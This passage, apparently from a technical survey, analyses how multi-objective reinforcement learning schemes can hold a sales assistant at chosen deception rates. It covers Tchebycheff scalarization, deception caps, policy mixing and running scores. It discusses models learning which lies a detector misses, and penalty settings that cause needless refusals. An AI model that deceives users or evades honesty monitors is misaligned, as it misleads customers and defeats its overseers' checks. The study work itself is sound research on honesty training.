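An intermediate policy matters more when the honesty measure makes mistakes. Suppose the sales assistant can give a specific true reply that earns 0.50, a vague reply that earns 0.30 or a deceptive reply that earns 1.00, and loses λ whenever a judge flags its reply. The judge flags every deceptive reply, no vague ones and, by mistake, some true ones. If it flags 10% of true replies, they score 0.50 − 0.1λ on average, which is the best score for λ between 0.56 and 2. Above 2, the vague reply scores best. If the judge flags 40% of true replies, they are not the best choice at any λ. The assistant then scores best by lying when λ is below 0.7 and by being vague when it is above.

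According to this second judge, a completely honest assistant has a deception rate of 0.4. Its policy falls in an inward bend of the frontier, between vagueness and lying. Even a developer who wants only honesty may therefore need a policy with an intermediate measured deception rate.

High penalties can also cause needless refusals. In Mohamadi and colleagues' mathematics sweep, raising λ from 5 to 10 eliminated far more correct answers than wrong ones. Only some users would accept that trade, so the argument for intermediate settings is much stronger for abstention than for statements the model internally represents as false.

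### Minimizing the larger shortfall

Tchebycheff scalarization (also spelled Chebyshev) replaces the weighted sum with a maximum. The developer chooses an ideal point, usually the best achievable value of each objective on its own, and measures how far a policy falls short of it on each objective. Training then minimizes the larger of the weighted shortfalls. For the sales assistant, the ideal point is a task reward of 1 with no deception. With weight w on task reward and 1 − w on honesty, the score to minimize is

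max{w(1 − R), (1 − w)D}.

The honest policy (D = 0, R = 0.50) scores 0.5w, and the deceptive one (D = 1, R = 1.00) scores 1 − w, where lower is better. The selective policy (D = 0.4, R = 0.62) scores the larger of 0.38w and 0.4(1 − w). It beats the honest policy when w is above 0.444, because 0.4(1 − w) is then less than 0.5w. It beats the deceptive policy when w is below 0.725, because 0.38w is then less than 1 − w. Between those weights, the selective policy is the best of the three, although no weighted sum selects it.

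| w | Honest | Selective | Deceptive | Best of the three | D of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.600 | Honest | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.500 | Selective | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.228 | 0.400 | Selective | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 0.350 | 0.266 | 0.300 | Selective | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.304 | 0.200 | Deceptive | 0.67 |

The last column assumes that the assistant can also choose at random between honesty and deception, which makes the frontier the line R = 0.5 + 0.5D. The task shortfall on that line is 0.5(1 − D). As D rises, the weighted task shortfall shrinks and the weighted honesty shortfall grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

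0.5w(1 − D) = (1 − w)D, which gives D = 0.5w/(1 − 0.5w).

Each w selects a different mixture. The developer sets w to 0.571 to get D = 0.4, and an error of 0.01 in w changes D by about 0.01. With a weighted sum, an equally small error in λ near 0.5 can change D from 0 to 1.

These mixtures are best only if the developer applies the formula to average scores. Applying it to each reply's scores instead produces an ordinary reward that any RL algorithm can use. A mixture then scores the average of its parts, so it cannot beat the best of them. The selective policy scores highest for w between 0.444 and 0.725, even if the assistant can randomize, although deception still jumps at both ends of that range. The choice between averages and single replies determines whether the developer gets occasional outright lies or constant mild shading.

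### What the guarantees cover

Qiu and colleagues prove that Tchebycheff scalarization can reach every Pareto-optimal policy with some set of positive weights, whether or not policies may randomize. If a set of weights has only one solution, that solution is Pareto optimal. They also prove that each point on the frontier has a set of weights for which every solution achieves that point's scores, so the developer needs to find only one solution per set of weights.

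The formula's weakness is that it can give two policies the same score even when one is better. Suppose a second selective policy has the same D of 0.4 but a higher task reward of 0.65. At w = 0.5, both policies score 0.20 because each one's honesty shortfall is larger than its task reward shortfall. The extra task reward doesn't change the score, so training could end at the worse policy.

Smooth Tchebycheff scalarization fixes this by letting both shortfalls count. For the sales assistant, it minimizes

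μ log[exp(w(1 − R)/μ) + exp((1 − w)D/μ)],

where μ is a positive smoothing parameter. The result is never below the larger weighted shortfall and exceeds it by at most 0.69μ. In the tie above, the policy with more task reward now scores better. Smoothing also helps gradient-based training. The ordinary maximum has no derivative where the two weighted shortfalls are equal, which is exactly where the best mixture lies. According to the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), this slows convergence so much that reducing the error tenfold takes on the order of 100 times as many steps.

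Too much smoothing brings back the original problem. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the objective approaches a weighted sum as μ grows. At w = 0.6, the selective policy is the best of the three when μ = 0.1, but the honest policy is best when μ = 0.3. At μ = 1, the selective policy is not the best for any w. Qiu and colleagues prove that any positive μ works for stochastic policies, but that μ must be below some threshold for deterministic policies.

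Qiu and colleagues' algorithm returns a mixture of policies instead of training a single intermediate one. It keeps an adjustable weight on each shortfall and increases the weight on the larger one. In every round, it finds the best deterministic policy for the current weighted sum. After T rounds, the mixture picks one of the T policies at random and follows it for a whole episode. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. On the sales assistant's straight frontier, each round would produce complete honesty or complete deception, and only the mixture would be intermediate. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the last policy alone can converge to the right tradeoff, and how to design an algorithm that returns a deterministic policy. Their proofs also assume a finite table of states and actions, which language models don't have.

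### A cap on the deception rate

A developer can also limit deception directly by maximizing R subject to D ≤ 0.4. Of the three sales policies, the selective one is optimal under this cap. If the assistant may randomize between policies, the optimum is the mixture that misleads 40% of customers and earns 0.70. Ramirez and colleagues note that caps can reach every Pareto-optimal tradeoff, including those a weighted sum misses. A cap is also easier to interpret than λ because it is in the same units as the deception rate.

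Training to the cap is difficult. The usual Lagrangian method makes λ adjustable and adds η(D − 0.4) to it after each update, where η is a step size, without letting λ fall below zero. Suppose every update finds the best policy for the current λ. While the assistant lies, λ rises until it passes 0.5 and the assistant becomes honest. Deception is then below the cap, so λ falls back under 0.5 and the lying resumes. Each deceptive update raises λ by 0.6η and each honest one lowers it by 0.4η, so about 40% of updates are deceptive in the long run. The average over training meets the cap, but no individual checkpoint has D = 0.4. If λ settles at exactly 0.5, every mixture gets the same penalized reward, so training doesn't favor the one at the cap.

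Real training changes the policy gradually, which makes it possible to damp the cycle. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a λ that reacts too slowly allows violations, while one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overcautious. One remedy, from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), makes λ respond to the current size of the violation and its rate of change as well as to past violations.

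Ramirez and colleagues tried a similar controller on a one-variable problem whose frontier bends inward. Every fixed penalty either broke the limit or stayed so far within it that performance suffered. With enough damping, the controller reached the exact solution at every limit tested. They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. The adjustable penalty met this target across a wide range of step sizes, but none of the fixed penalties they tried did. These results show that a cap can hold training at a point that no fixed λ selects, though neither test involved RL or a language model.

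*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses the oscillation instead of suppressing it. The policy receives the current multiplier as an input, and the multiplier keeps updating after training. An assistant built this way would alternate between honesty and deception during deployment and meet the cap on average over the long run.

A developer who wants no deception at all can set a cap of zero, which is much easier to train with than an intermediate cap. *ReLOAD* (2023), which studies convergence in constrained RL, explains informally why extreme limits seldom cause oscillation. Deception can never be below a cap of zero, so λ never falls, which avoids the oscillation.

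### Mixing policies on purpose

Sending a fixed share of customers to a deceptive model and the rest to an honest one sets D directly, and further training cannot change the split. But the developer would knowingly give some customers a model that misleads them throughout, which is hard to defend if outright lies do disproportionate harm.

Mixing is also a poor remedy for excessive abstention. Suppose a developer used the λ = 0 model from the mathematics sweep, which almost always answers, on a random 46% of problems and abstained on the rest. This policy would answer about 5.2% of all problems incorrectly and 40% correctly. The model trained with λ = 5 answered the same share incorrectly but 82% correctly, because it chose which problems to skip.

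### Keeping a running score

Some goals apply to each conversation separately. For example, a developer might want average deception within every conversation to stay below 0.4. How deceptive the next message can be then depends on the scores of the earlier messages, so the policy needs a running total of them.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) illustrates this with a two-step task. The first step gives 4 points on one of two objectives at random. On the second step, the agent chooses which objective receives another 4 points, and its utility is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that knows the first result can always balance the totals and get a utility of 4. An agent that doesn't know it guesses wrong half the time and gets 0, so it averages 2.

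Vamplew and Foale point out, as earlier work had not, that the agent still needs its running total after deployment, when it has stopped learning. For an honesty limit, a judge or lie detector might have to score every message in live conversations. They suggest training a reward model to estimate the scores when the true ones are unavailable, and training the policy on those estimates as well. In an extended version of their example, a policy trained on true scores averages 2 when it has only estimates, while a policy trained on the estimates takes a safer route worth 3.

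Language models may sometimes avoid this problem. A model can reread its earlier messages, so it could in principle work out the total itself if the score depends only on text it can see. It could not do so if the judge relies on facts the model cannot see. The problem also does not arise when each episode is a single reply, as in the lie-detector experiments.

### How non-linear objectives perform

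Even if an objective makes an intermediate policy optimal, training may not find it. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GraphAllocBench*, using a simulated city where an agent divides limited resources among competing needs. The agent receives the preference weights as an input, so a single policy must cover the whole frontier. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the RL algorithm on which GRPO is based. Of the scalarizations they tried, smooth Tchebycheff was the most robust on highly non-convex frontiers.

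The smooth Tchebycheff agent still did badly on the hardest problems. Jiang and colleagues measured hypervolume as a share of the best possible value, and the agent reached 100% on a simple convex problem but only 28% and 30% on two problems with non-convex, disconnected frontiers. Those were the best results of the four methods they compared. On the first of the two problems, the standard deviation across five seeds was 21 percentage points, so chance had a large effect.

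The rewards explain part of the failure. In some of these problems, an objective gives no reward until production passes a threshold, and the agent often spent resources without reaching it. Deception that is rewarded only if the whole story is consistent could create the same difficulty. The agent also had to estimate the ideal point from the best rewards it had seen so far, so the training objective changed with each new record. In honesty training, the ideal deception rate is known to be 0, so only the best task reward would need an estimate, perhaps from a run with λ = 0. But knowing the ideal point is not enough, since Shah and Jeewa's Chebyshev agents ended with only 3 of the 10 treasure policies.

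Non-linear objectives worked less well in another preference-conditioned PPO method, from 2026. PPO limits each update by clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%. According to the paper, this limit works only when the gradient is proportional to the advantage, and non-linear objectives break that proportionality.

In one attempt, they combined the objectives' losses with a smooth maximum, much like smooth Tchebycheff. The effective weights then changed from batch to batch, which altered the size of the updates in ways that clipping could not control. A sharp maximum made training unstable, a gentle one behaved like a weighted sum, and they found no setting in between that worked across their tasks. They also tried giving each objective a weight inversely proportional to its margin above a worst-case value. When the margin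 was small, slight errors in estimating it produced huge weights. Limiting the weights stabilized training but removed the property that was supposed to let the method reach the frontier's inward bend.

They report no scores for these failures, so it is hard to tell how close any version came to working. The difference from Jiang and colleagues may come from where the non-linear step occurs. Jiang and colleagues compute the Tchebycheff score first and give PPO an ordinary reward, while the failed versions alter the advantages or losses inside PPO. Computing the score before PPO looks safer for honesty training.

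The same developers then kept the weighted sum and changed only the order of operations, clipping each objective's update separately before weighting it. On a simulated humanoid robot, training collapsed to a single policy when weighting came first. Clipping first produced a range of policies and 2.5 times the hypervolume. A weighted sum could therefore reach some of the missing compromises on such tasks, but poor training had kept it from finding them. The developers acknowledge that their method would still find only the extremes on a frontier like Deep Sea Treasure's.

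### Tests on language models

Most multi-objective training of language models still uses weighted sums. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey of GRPO and its successors, describes multi-objective methods as combining rewards into a calibrated weighted sum. Several newer methods change the weights or how training applies them. *MO-GRPO* (2025) rescales rewards so that the one with the highest variance doesn't dominate, and tests this on simple bandit problems, translation and instruction following. *SAW* (2026) adjusts the weights during training and reports results on summarization.

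*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) combines the objectives' gradients to reach a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change improves every objective at once. This doesn't let a developer choose a particular compromise. For the sales assistant, complete honesty, complete deception and every mixture of the two are all Pareto-stationary.

*C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules, replaces the weighted sum with a geometric mean or a smooth minimum. It argues that weighted sums push the model to sacrifice one chemical property for another. But a non-linear objective doesn't always favour an intermediate policy. The equally weighted geometric mean of task reward and honesty is 0.71 for the honest sales policy, 0.61 for the selective one and 0 for the deceptive one, so maximizing it selects the honest policy.

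None of these five works tests whether a non-linear objective can hold an intermediate level of honesty. *TruthRL* (2025) measures truthfulness but uses a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining and −1 for a hallucination. The closest positive evidence is about abstention. Arora and colleagues' logarithmic objective produced intermediate levels of caution, and Che and colleagues' scored confidence report let developers set the threshold after training. Deliberate lying is a harder test because a model can satisfy an intermediate target by learning which lies the detector misses. A Tchebycheff score or a cap would then keep the measured deception rate steady while the true rate rose.
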